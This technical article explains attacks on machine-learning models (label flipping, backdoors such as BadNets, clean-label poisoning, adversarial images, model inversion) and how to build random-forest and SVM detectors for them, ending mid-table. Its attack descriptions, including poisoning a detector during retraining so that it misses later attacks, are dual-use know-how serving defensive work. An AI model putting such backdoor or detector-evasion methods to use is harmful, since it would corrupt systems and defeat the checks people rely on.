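# Detecting Attacks on AI Systems with Random Forests, Support Vector Machines and Other Supervised Classifiers

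## The three attacks and what a trained detector decides

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. They can corrupt the data before training, craft inputs that cause the finished model to make errors, or query the model until its answers reveal something about the people in its training data. One defence is to run a second model, the detector, alongside the model being protected, called the target model. The detector is a classifier that labels an input, a training sample, a whole model or a record of queries as attack or benign. A supervised detector learns from examples that already have one of these labels. Random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, and support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a boundary, are common choices. Researchers also use logistic regression,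 boosted trees and small neural networks.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks partly by when they happen. Data poisoning happens during training, while adversarial inputs (filed under "evasion") and model inversion (filed under "data reconstruction") happen once the model is in use. The timing determines what a detector can inspect.

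### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters some of the samples the target model will learn from. The crudest version is label flipping, which *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) defines as poisoning in which the attacker controls the labels of a fraction of the training points. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) gave random wrong labels to 5%, 10% or 20% of 8,000 images of handwritten digits. At 20%, a logistic regression's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. The accuracy of a random forest trained on the same data fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

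A backdoor is more selective: the model learns to give the attacker's chosen label when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and otherwise behaves normally. To create one, the attacker adds the trigger to some training samples and gives them that label. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues poisoned a traffic-sign model this way, then photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned model. Clean test images contain no triggers, so good results on them are no evidence that a backdoor is absent.

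Clean-label poisoning removes the most obvious clue, the wrong label. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a dog-versus-fish classifier to misread one chosen image *t*, say a fish. They started from an ordinary picture *b* of a dog and computed a poison image

$$p = \underset{x}{\mathrm{argmin}} \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

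where *f(x)* is the network's internal representation of an image just before the output layer. The first term pulls the poison towards the fish in that representation. The second, weighted by β, keeps it looking like the dog, so an honest reviewer labels it "dog". Retraining then shifts the decision boundary to put the poison on the dog side, and the nearby fish goes with it. One poison image was enough in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2% on average. The setting did favour the attacker: only the last layer was retrained, and it had more weights than there were training images. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained the whole network, they needed about 50 poison images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

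Poisoning leaves evidence in the training data and in the trained model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) separates methods that look for corrupted training samples from methods that flag a corrupted model after training. A company that trains its own model can inspect every sample, but someone who downloads a finished model from a public repository may be able to check only the model. A backdoor attack also leaves evidence in the model's inputs, because the attacker must eventually submit one that contains the trigger.

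### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has modified so that a deployed model gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice, but it can be visible. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack in which researchers fooled a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. This resembles the Post-it case, but Gu and colleagues had trained their model to respond to the Post-it. The sticker attack exploits errors that the model already makes, so it needs no access to training.

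The evidence is a single input, which the detector can examine before or alongside the target model. Attackers who can only send queries (a black-box attack) also leave behind the queries they use to probe the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Attackers with full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack) can compute the modified input on their own machines without sending these queries.

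Image attacks usually work under a limit on the perturbation, meaning the difference between the original and the modified image. Three ways of measuring it recur:

- L0 counts how many values changed.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

In a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by 0.5 gives an L0 of 1 and an L2 and L-infinity of 0.5. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 2.8 and an L-infinity of 0.1. An attack can therefore be small by one measure and large by another, and which measure it keeps small affects how it changes the image.

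Detection studies keep returning to the same few attack algorithms:

- FGSM (fast gradient sign method) computes once how the model's error depends on each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the error.
- BIM (basic iterative method) repeats FGSM in smaller steps.
- PGD (projected gradient descent) also takes repeated steps, usually from a random start, and after each one brings the image back inside an L2 or L-infinity limit.
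- Carlini–Wagner searches for a small change that still produces the wrong label, and has L0, L2 and L-infinity versions.
- DeepFool treats the network as roughly linear around the input and steps towards the nearest decision boundary, keeping the L2 change small.
- JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack) finds the few pixels with the most influence on the output and changes only those, which keeps L0 low.
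- AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, and succeeds if any of them does.

An attack family is a group of attacks that share a method or a limit. Real attackers may use none of these families. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

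### Model inversion

In model inversion, the attacker uses a model's outputs to infer the data behind them. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* describes an attack by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart on facial recognition models that return a name and a confidence score for each image. Given only a person's name, their algorithm adjusts an image step by step to raise the model's confidence in that name, until a recognisable face appears. The researchers then asked online workers to use the image to pick the person out of a line-up. For one of the three models, a softmax classifier, the workers chose correctly more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled came close to 95%.

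Model inversion produces a representative of a class. Vassilev and colleagues stress that it cannot directly reconstruct the training records, but if a class contains only one person's face, the representative can still reveal what that person looks like.

The evidence of an inversion attack is a series of queries. *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, groups inversion with other "oracle" attacks, in which an attacker submits a series of crafted inputs and studies the outputs. A defender may learn little from a single query because the pattern lies in how the queries relate to one another. A detector therefore has to work on the record of an account or session.

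The owner doesn't get this evidence if an attacker can download the model and run the attack privately. Even when the owner can see the queries, there may be few of them. Fredrikson and colleagues describe an earlier attack on a model for dosing the drug warfarin. The attack tried each possible value of a patient's genetic marker and kept the one that best fitted the known data. The number of model runs grows only with the number of possible values, which may be a handful for a genetic marker.

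### A rule, a trained classifier or an anomaly detector

The detector has a different task from the target model. For a traffic-sign model, the detector only has to decide whether an image has been tampered with, not which sign it shows. It bases this decision on features, which are numbers measured from whatever it inspects. The detector can be separate from the target model or share parts with it. ENISA gives the example of a small subnetwork, trained to spot adversarial examples, that developers add to a larger neural network.

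Training a classifier is only one way to build a detector. Engineers at a face recognition service could instead write a rule by hand to catch inversion attempts, such as blocking any account that sends more than 1,000 queries an hour. The rule needs no attack examples and is easy to understand. However, it misses attackers who stay under the limit and blocks legitimate customers who exceed it, such as an airport on a busy morning.

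The engineers could instead collect query records from known inversion attacks and from ordinary customers, label them, and train a classifier. Training finds combinations of measurements that separate the two groups, including combinations nobody would have thought to write down. This method requires labeled records, and the result depends heavily on which attacks those records cover.

The engineers can instead fit an anomaly detector to ordinary customers' records alone, without examples of attacks. It flags whatever departs from those records, so it can in principle catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But it may also flag innocent customers, since unusual behaviour is often harmless, and miss a skilled attacker whose behaviour looks ordinary. Vassilev and colleagues point out that anomaly detection in security needs very low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms, which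 is hard to achieve.

### A signature is a region

For a trained classifier, an attack's "signature" is a region of feature space, which has one axis for each feature. In older antivirus software, a signature could be an exact string of bytes, and changing one byte was enough to defeat it.

Decision trees show this most plainly. As Fredrikson and colleagues set out, a tree cuts feature space into separate regions *R*₁ to *Rₘ*, and its prediction is

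$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

where φᵢ(x) is 1 if *x* falls in region *Rᵢ* and 0 otherwise, and *wᵢ* is the most common label among the training examples in that region. Say one region covers accounts with more than 300 queries an hour whose successive images differ by less than 2%, and that it held 45 attack records and 5 benign ones during training. Any new record that lands there comes out as an attack, with a score of 45/50, or 0.9. A random forest averages such scores over many trees with different cuts. An SVM in its basic form divides the space with a single flat boundary.

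So a detector can flag an attack that matches no training example, provided its measurements fall in the region the detector labels as an attack. It will also flag a harmless record that falls in that region and miss a harmful one that falls outside it.

### Counting the errors

Most detectors output a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The invented counts below are for a detector that has scored 100 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs.

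| Detector's score | Attacks | Benign inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 40 |
| Below 0.5 | 10 | 950 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 90 of the 100 attacks, a true-positive rate (or recall) of 90%. It also flags 50 of the 1,000 benign inputs, a false-positive rate of 5%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the false-positive rate to 1%, but it also lowers the true-positive rate to 60%. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags every input has a true-positive rate of 100%.

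The AUC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. The table gives an AUC of about 0.94 if ties within a score band count as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means benign inputs tend to score higher than attacks.

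### Attacks on forests and SVMs themselves

Attackers can poison or evade random forests and SVMs, like any other machine-learning model. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022), flipping 20% of the training labels raised an SVM's error to almost 50% when the attacker chose the labels well, while with simpler strategies such as random flipping the error hardly reached 30%. Label flipping barely affected the random forest in Khan and Abusager's experiment, but the forest was highly vulnerable to a backdoor. They stamped a small white square on some of the training digits and relabelled them as zeros, and the forest then classified every test digit with the square as a zero, even with only 5% of the training data poisoned. Its accuracy on clean digits stayed within half a percentage point of normal.

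In both experiments the forest or SVM was the target model. How well a model withstands attack doesn't indicate how well it recognises attacks on other models, or the reverse. Both abilities matter when an attacker targets the detector itself. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that guard industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on fresh data because the plant's normal readings drift. An attacker who feeds in imitations of corrupted sensor signals during retraining can train the detector to accept them, so that it misses the real attack later.

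## Building a labelled set and training a random forest or support vector machine

A supervised detector may need thousands of labelled attacks, and few organisations have recorded that many against their own model. Logs alone do not supply enough labelled examples, because an unnoticed attack looks like ordinary traffic in them. Defenders therefore usually attack their own model and keep the results, which need no separate labelling because whoever ran the attack knows which inputs it changed.

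### Simulating attacks

Defenders can use a toolkit instead of programming each attack themselves. The best known is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source Python library that began at IBM. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes its common interface for models built in TensorFlow, PyTorch and other frameworks, which lets one script run many attacks on any of them. The project's page at Trusted-AI lists four kinds of attack: evasion, poisoning, extraction (copying a model through its answers) and inference (learning about its training data, as in model inversion). *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) surveyed the few libraries that include poisoning and found that ART had the most attacks and defences.

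Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020), in *RAID*, used ART to build a labelled set for a random forest that detects adversarial images. They split 10,000 test images in half and removed any that the target model already misclassified. They then ran six attacks on each half: FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and JSMA. They discarded the attacked images that the model still classified correctly and labelled the rest as adversarial. They trained the forest on one half and tested it on the other.

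Throwing out failed attacks keeps the labels clean, because an image that didn't fool the model may be hard to tell from an ordinary one. But a live service also receives failed attacks, and an operator who wants early warning of probing would keep them in the set and label them as attacks.

The attack settings also affect which examples the labelled set contains. Eniser and colleagues ran PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, which is a large change if brightness runs from 0 to 1. A detector trained only on such images has no examples of fainter versions of the same attack. For poisoning, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* cites a comparison in which the success of many attacks depended heavily on the experimental setting. It therefore makes sense to simulate each attack at several strengths and record the strength with each label.

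For poisoning and inversion, a single labelled example can take much more work to produce. A detector that classifies whole models needs many models to train on, some clean and some backdoored, and each model counts as one example. A detector that classifies query records needs complete simulated attack sessions, plus sessions from ordinary customers.

Defenders who collect suspicious models should also be careful about opening them. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a flaw in how one component of ART, up to version 1.20.1, loads model files. A malicious file can run the attacker's code on the machine that loads it.

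The main weakness of simulated labels is that they cover only attacks that someone has already programmed. For instance, the six attacks in Eniser and colleagues' set include nothing like the cropped and blurred images that fooled the commercial phishing detector. A held-out-family test, which leaves one family of attacks out of training and then tests on it, shows how much worse the classifier does on attacks missing from its training set.

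### Choosing the benign examples

If all the benign examples are untouched images, the detector can learn to flag any image with altered pixels, and it will then flag grainy photographs once in use. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, avoided this by making two copies of each normal image, one attacked and one with random noise, and labelling both the normal and the noisy image as benign. Following earlier studies, they reasoned that a neural network should cope with random noise, so a noisy input shouldn't count as an attack.

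The noise has to change the image as much as the attack does, or the detector can simply learn to measure the size of the change. For most attacks, Ma and colleagues added Gaussian noise of matching size. For JSMA, they randomly picked as many pixels as the attack had changed and set each to its minimum or maximum value. The detector then has to rely on the direction of the change, which is random in the noisy images but chosen to cause an error in the attacked ones.

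A useful feature should respond to that difference. Ma and colleagues' feature measures how an input's nearest neighbours are spaced inside the target model. They computed it for 100 small colour photographs. At the model's last layer, normal and noisy images had such similar values that their plotted lines overlapped, while the attacked images had clearly higher values.

Eniser and colleagues used noisy images only for testing, adding about 5,000 to a test on Carlini–Wagner attacks. In all their comparison tests, including this one, the random forest's AUC was at least 0.95 on handwritten digits and 0.85 on colour photographs. Some features therefore work on noisy images even when the training set contains none, but the defender has to test whether they do. Gaussian noise is also only one kind of harmless change. Real users send compressed, blurred and badly lit images, which belong among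 the benign examples too.

The ratio of attacks to benign examples matters too. When Eniser and colleagues trained and tested the forest on one attack at a time, with roughly equal classes, its false-positive rate on digits was 6% or lower. With all six attacks together, attacked images outnumbered clean ones by nearly five to one, and the rate rose to 16%. On colour photographs, where the ratio was above seven to one, it reached 34%, although overall accuracy was 95%. Some of the increase may come from mixing easy attacks with hard ones. But the AUC on digits remained 0.99, so the forest still ranked the images well, and its main fault was labelling too many of them as attacks. A defender can correct this by sampling equal numbers from each class or by giving the rarer class more weight. The *Support Vector Machines* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, recommends such weights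 for unbalanced data.

### Keeping copies of one original together

The labelled set may contain eight versions of a single photograph: one clean, one noisy and six attacked. If the defender splits the set at random, the FGSM version may land in the training set and the BIM version in the test set. The detector is then tested on a near-copy of an example it was trained on, so the test overstates how well it will do on new photographs.

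The remedy is to split the originals before attacking them. Eniser and colleagues did this with their two halves. Ma and colleagues put 80% of the correctly classified originals in the training set and 20% in the test set, and kept the test images out of every training step, including the choice of settings. Likewise, all queries from one simulated attacker belong on the same side of the split, as do all backdoored models that started from the same trained network.

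### Eight cases

The invented cases below illustrate both algorithms. High-frequency energy measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of an image consists of fine, pixel-to-pixel detail, which attacks often add. Confidence is the probability the target model assigns to its top label. It tends to be low when an attack stops just past the decision boundary, as in case H.

| Case | Label | High-frequency energy | Model confidence |
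|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B | Clean | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| C | Clean | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| D | Clean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| E | Attack | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| F | Attack | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| G | Attack | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| H | Attack | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The detector's job is to label a new case, N, with energy 0.45 and confidence 0.65.

### Random forest

A decision tree starts with all the training cases in one group and looks for the split that best separates the classes. A common measure of how mixed a group is, Gini impurity, is

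$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where *pₖ* is the share of the group that belongs to class *k*. A group with only one class has an impurity of 0. The eight cases are half clean and half attack, so their impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5.

The algorithm tries every feature and every threshold between neighbouring values. Splitting at an energy of 0.5 puts A, B, C, D and H on the low side, which is four clean cases and one attack, with an impurity of 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. The high side has three attacks and an impurity of 0. Weighting each side by its number of cases gives

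$$\tfrac{5}{8}\times 0.32 + \tfrac{3}{8}\times 0 = 0.2$$

The best split on confidence, at 0.7, only reduces impurity to 0.33, so the tree splits on energy. It then splits the low-energy group at a confidence of 0.6, which isolates H and leaves every group pure. The finished tree flags a case if its energy is above 0.5 or its confidence is 0.6 or lower. N narrowly misses both conditions, so the tree labels it clean with a score of 0.

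That score hides how close the call was. With slightly different training cases, the thresholds would have moved and N could have come out as an attack. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, reduced this instability by growing many trees that differ at random:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, which means picking cases at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the training set. Some cases appear several times, and about a third don't appear at all.
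2. Grow a tree on that sample. At each split, consider only a small random subset of the features and take the best split among them.
3. Keep splitting until the tree reaches full size, without pruning it back.
4. Repeat, then run each new case through every tree and combine the answers.

The example has two features, so each split might consider just one. If a tree grown on all eight cases is given confidence at its first split, it will split at 0.7 and flag N, whereas the tree above passes it. Averaging over many trees gives N a score between 0 and 1, which reflects the real doubt about it.

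Breiman gave each tree in the forest one vote. According to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, scikit-learn instead averages the trees' estimates, where each tree's estimate is the share of attacks in the leaf, or final group, that the new case reaches. If every leaf contains only attacks or only non-attacks, the two methods give the same score.

The random choice of features is there to make the trees disagree. If all the trees made the same mistakes, averaging them would achieve nothing. Breiman proved a limit on the forest's error rate:

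$$\text{error} \le \frac{\bar\rho\,(1-s^2)}{s^2}$$

Here *s*, the strength, is the average margin by which the trees' votes for the right class exceed those for the wrong class with the most votes, and ρ̄ is the average correlation between trees. More accurate trees and lower correlation both reduce the limit, but giving each split more features to choose from makes the trees both more accurate and more correlated.

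Breiman tested this on artificial data with ten classes and 1,000 features that each carried very little information. With ten random features per split, a single tree was wrong 65% of the time on average, but the whole forest was wrong only 3.0% of the time. The best possible error rate was 1.0%. The formula is useful for choosing which way to adjust the settings, but not for predicting the error. With Breiman's measured strength and correlation, it allows an error rate of about 87% for this forest.

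The out-of-bag error estimates a random forest's accuracy on new cases by classifying each training case using only the trees whose bootstrap samples left it out. Breiman cites evidence that this estimate is as accurate as one from a separate test set of the same size as the training set. With simulated attacks, however, the bootstrap leaves out individual rows, so a tree trained without the FGSM version of a photograph was probably trained on another version of it. The out-of-bag error will then be too low, and the defender still needs a test set made from different originals.

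Random forests need little tuning. On Breiman's datasets, using one random feature per split instead of a larger number changed the error rate by less than one percentage point on average. Eniser and colleagues used 32 trees. Doubling that to 64 raised the AUC by at most 0.01, and using 128 gave no further improvement.

### Support vector machine

An SVM labels attacks +1 and clean cases −1, and gives each case a score, *f(x)*. In the simplest version,

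$$f(x) = w\cdot x + b$$

where *w* holds one weight per feature and *b* is a constant offset. A positive score means attack, and the boundary is where the score is 0. Many boundaries may separate the training cases, and the SVM picks the one with the widest empty strip around it. This strip, the margin, runs from a score of −1 to a score of +1 and has a width of 2/‖*w*‖, so small weights mean a wide margin.

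Real classes usually overlap, so Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, introduced a "soft" margin that lets some training cases fall inside the strip or on the wrong side, at a price. In the form most software uses, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i f(x_i)\bigr)$$

where *yᵢ* is the label of case *i*. The second part is the hinge loss. An attack with a score of 1 or more costs nothing, one with a score of 0.3 costs 0.7, and one with a score of −0.5, on the wrong side of the boundary, costs 1.5. The penalty *C* sets how much these costs matter compared with a wide margin. With a high *C* the SVM tries to get every training case right, including any with wrong labels. The scikit-learn guide advises lowering *C* when the data are noisy.

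A straight boundary can't enclose a cluster of attacks surrounded by clean cases. One way round this is to add new features built from the old ones, such as squares and products, and draw a straight boundary in the larger space. The number of features quickly becomes absurd, though. Cortes and Vapnik note that polynomials of degree 4 or 5 in 200 features may need a billion dimensions. Fortunately, training and scoring only ever use the features to compare pairs of cases. A kernel function *K* computes that comparison directly, without building the larger space. The usual choice is the radial kernel:

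$$K(x,x') = \exp\left(-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger γ makes it fall faster, so each training case influences a smaller neighbourhood. The score becomes

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,K(x_i,x) + b$$

Each weight αᵢ lies between 0 and *C*, so *C* also caps the influence of any single training case. Most weights are usually 0. The cases with positive weights, called support vectors, lie on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. Deleting the other cases would not change the boundary.

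With γ = 2 and *C* = 10, training on the eight cases gives three support vectors. D, which is clean, has α = 6.42. The attacks G and H have α = 3.21 each, and *b* = 0.76. To score N, first compare it with each of them:

- The squared distance from N to D is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, so *K* = exp(−0.09) = 0.914.
- The squared distance from N to G is 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.085, so *K* = exp(−0.17) = 0.844. The distance to H is the same.

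Then

$$f(N) = 3.21\times 0.844 + 3.21\times 0.844 - 6.42\times 0.914 + 0.76 = 0.31$$

The score is positive, so the SVM flags N, which the single tree labelled clean. The tree could only split on one feature at a time, and N met neither of its conditions. The SVM's boundary runs diagonally between D on one side and G and H on the other, so moderately high energy and moderately low confidence can together be enough to flag a case. The eight cases don't show which answer is right. The score of 0.31 is also well inside the margin, so the alarm is weak.

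The score isn't a probability. Platt scaling converts it into one with an S-shaped curve:

$$P(\text{attack}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(A f(x)+B)}$$

The constants *A* and *B* come from fitting a logistic regression to the SVM's scores on labelled cases that it did not train on. If *A* = −2 and *B* = 0, N's probability of being an attack would be 1/(1 + exp(−0.62)), or 65%. This figure assumes that attacks are as common among real inputs as among the calibration cases. If half the calibration cases are attacks but only one real input in 10,000 is, 65% is far too high.

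### Choosing between them

**Feature scaling.** The radial kernel works with distances, so the units matter. If confidence in the example is recorded as 90 instead of 0.90 and γ stays at 2, any two cases with different confidence are so far apart that their kernel value is practically 0, and the SVM can learn almost nothing from one about the other. The scikit-learn guide recommends putting all features on a similar scale, and new cases need the same conversion as the training data. By contrast, a tree's threshold would just move from 0.6 to 60. LIMSWiki's *Random forest* quotes a standard textbook's statement that rescaling features does not affect how trees learn.

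Random forests and SVMs can both handle many features. An SVM can work even with more features than training cases, though the scikit-learn guide warns that the choice of kernel and penalty is then crucial to avoid overfitting. With a radial kernel, every irrelevant feature also adds to the distances between cases, which makes the useful features harder to detect. A forest can ignore a useless feature by not splitting on it, and Breiman's experiment shows that it can combine a thousand weak ones. Adding features doesn't always help. Eniser and colleagues trained their forest on the activity of 64 randomly chosen neurons from the target model, and using 256 made no significant difference.

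The training time of scikit-learn's kernel SVM grows between the square and the cube of the number of training cases, so ten times as many cases take 100 to 1,000 times as long. According to the library's documentation, training may become impractical beyond tens of thousands of cases. Simulated attacks can easily produce a set that large, since applying six attacks to 5,000 images gives up to 35,000 images, including the originals. A linear SVM can handle millions of cases, but it can only draw straight boundaries. Eniser and colleagues trained their random forest on 10,000 images in less than 30 seconds on a 32-core machine, and it then needed only milliseconds per image. The time an SVM takes to score an input depends on how many support vectors it keeps.

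Breiman proposed measuring how much a random forest relies on a feature by shuffling that feature's values among the out-of-bag cases and seeing how much the error rises. This can mislead when two features carry the same information. In Breiman's diabetes data, one feature alone gave an error of 29.7%, and adding another that had also looked important reduced it only to 29.4%, because the two overlapped. Many libraries also report a quicker measure based on how much each feature reduces impurity, but according to scikit-learn's documentation, it favours features with many distinct values and reflects only the training data. A radial SVM has no comparable built-in summary. An analyst can look up which support vectors a flagged case most resembles, which helps explain that alarm but explains little about the detector as a whole.

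A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are attacks. Neither random forests nor SVMs guarantee this. A forest's average score lies between 0 and 1, but it reaches the extremes only when nearly all the trees agree. An SVM's score must be converted to a probability, for example by Platt scaling. According to scikit-learn's guide, the library's built-in version is slow on large datasets and can produce probabilities that disagree with the SVM's predicted label. A copy of the library's code on GitVerse marks that option as deprecated from version 1.9, in favour of a separate calibration step that works with either kind of detector. Raw scores are enough if the only aim is to rank inputs by how suspicious they are.

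For most defenders with a table of measured features and a large simulated set, a random forest is easier to start with. It needs no feature scaling, trains quickly and has few settings that matter. An SVM is worth trying when labelled examples are scarce, as they are when each example is a whole model, and when the boundary is likely to be smooth. Far from the training data, a radial SVM's score approaches the constant term *b* whatever the input, unlike a random forest's.

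### When to use logistic regression or boosted trees

Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve to give a probability. It trains quickly and needs few examples, and each weight shows whether increasing a feature raises or lowers that probability. It would do well on the eight cases because a straight line separates them. Energy minus confidence is −0.5 or lower for every clean case and about −0.1 or higher for every attack.

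Researchers often choose logistic regression to test a feature rather than to build the best detector. Ma and colleagues trained theirs on one number for each layer of the target model and described the result as a baseline. If such a simple classifier can separate attacks from normal inputs, the measurements must account for most of its success. However, it misses combinations, such as high energy being suspicious only when confidence is also high, unless someone adds the combination as a feature.

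Boosted trees are a closer rival to the random forest. Boosting adds shallow trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, whereas a random forest grows deep trees independently. The scikit-learn documentation describes gradient boosting, the common modern form, as excellent for tabular data. The library's fast version also accepts missing values, which is convenient for query records with gaps. The documentation recommends trying both methods and comparing the results.

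Wrong training labels can harm boosting more than a random forest. Breiman randomly changed 5% of the training labels in nine datasets and compared a forest with AdaBoost, an early form of boosting. On congressional voting records, AdaBoost's error rate rose by 48.9% relative to its level with the original labels, and the forest's rose by 6.3%. On breast cancer data, the rises were 43.2% and 1.8%. AdaBoost keeps giving more weight to the cases it gets wrong, including those it counts as errors only because their labels are wrong. Modern gradient boosting usually minimises log loss, which, according to scikit-learn's documentation, is less sensitive to wrong labels than the exponential loss associated with AdaBoost, so the gap may now be smaller.

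In Eniser and colleagues' comparison, the random forest beat AdaBoost, a single decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each input by the most similar training examples. They did not try an SVM or gradient boosting. Their labels were unusually accurate because they had made every attack themselves and checked that it worked. If a defender adds real traffic to the training set and labels it benign because nobody complained, some of the examples labelled benign will be attacks, and these labelling errors favour the forest over AdaBoost.

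## Detecting adversarial images

For adversarial images, the choice of features usually matters more than the choice of classifier. *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) compared several classifiers on FGSM images using the same features. Logistic regression was 98.1% accurate, a random forest 97.8% and an SVM 96.1%. With logistic regression, switching from features of the image alone to features from inside the target model raised accuracy on Carlini–Wagner images from 54.7% to 86.8%.

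### Image features and model features

Many image features come from a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Harder and colleagues found that an attack's changes look random pixel by pixel but shift the spectrum systematically. Other features measure texture, or how sharply and in which direction brightness changes between neighbouring pixels (the gradient).

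Harder and colleagues trained logistic regression on one quarter of the frequency range at a time. On BIM images, each of the two middle quarters gave an AUC of at least 0.98, while the lowest quarter gave 0.54 and the highest gave 0.59, so the shift isn't simply extra fine detail.

Model features describe how the target model responds to the image. They are based on its activations, the outputs of its internal units. A detector can use the activations directly, as Eniser and colleagues' random forest did. It can also measure how close they are to those of clean images, as Ma and colleagues did, or how much the model's prediction varies when some units are randomly switched off.

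Image features can be computed from the image alone, so a company that rents another firm's model can use them, and one detector can protect several models. Computing model features requires access to the model's activations, which usually only the model's host has. The host also has to retrain the detector after replacing the model, because the new model's activations will differ.

Detection using image features is fast. In *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (2021), a neural network using several frequency features classified an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour pictures, in about 0.00014 seconds, and a larger photograph from ImageNet in 0.01 seconds.

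The target model has to compute its activations anyway, but a detector that uses them has many more values to process than the image contains. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 values, while some groups of layers that Harder and colleagues tested produced more than 130,000. Distance features also require comparing the image with clean images at each layer. *Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) used logistic regression to combine three kinds of distance score. The combination beat each score alone in 22 of 24 tests, but took roughly as long to compute as all three scores added together.

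### FeatureLens

FeatureLens is a recent detector that uses only image features. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, reduced each image to 51 numbers:

- Nine describe the frequency spectrum. They include the shares of energy in the low, middle and high bands, and the spectrum's entropy, a measure of disorder.
- Thirty-nine describe gradients. Three summarise their strength, and the other 36 form a histogram of their directions.
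- Two describe edges and texture.
- One measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images.

They put the features on a common scale and trained three classifiers: an SVM with a radial kernel, a neural network with two small hidden layers, and XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees.

The dataset contained 3,000 attacked and 3,000 normal images for each of four attacks: FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DAmageNet, which is a ready-made set of adversarial images based on ImageNet. The accuracies below are from the matched test, where the training and test attacks were the same.

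| Attack | SVM | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.80% | 99.60% | 99.75% |
| PGD | 98.10% | 99.40% | 99.85% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.40% | 99.50% | 99.70% |
| DAmageNet | 98.16% | 99.62% | 99.50% |

The paper describes the data split as 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test in one place, and as three equal parts in another. With either split, XGBoost's best result works out to only two or three errors in the whole test set.

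XGBoost relied most on frequency features, including the middle band's share of energy, which fits Harder and colleagues' finding about middle frequencies. Some gradient features also ranked high. When Yang and colleagues removed the 14 features that seemed to contribute least, performance on a mixture of attacks fell by about 5%, so those features were evidently more useful together than their individual importance scores suggested.

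Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that a flat boundary can separate clean and attacked images. It takes a clean image *x* and its attacked version *x′*, with feature vectors φ(*x*) and φ(*x′*), and sets the boundary's weights to

$$w = \phi(x') - \phi(x)$$

with the boundary halfway between the two points. This works for any two different points, but *w* changes with every pair of images, and a detector needs one boundary that works for all of them. The case for FeatureLens therefore rests on its experiments.

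### When the attack changes

Yang and colleagues also tested each detector on attacks missing from its training set. The table shows the average for each training attack and individual results for the detectors trained on PGD and Carlini–Wagner. Each cell gives accuracy, then AUC.

| Trained on | Tested on | SVM | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
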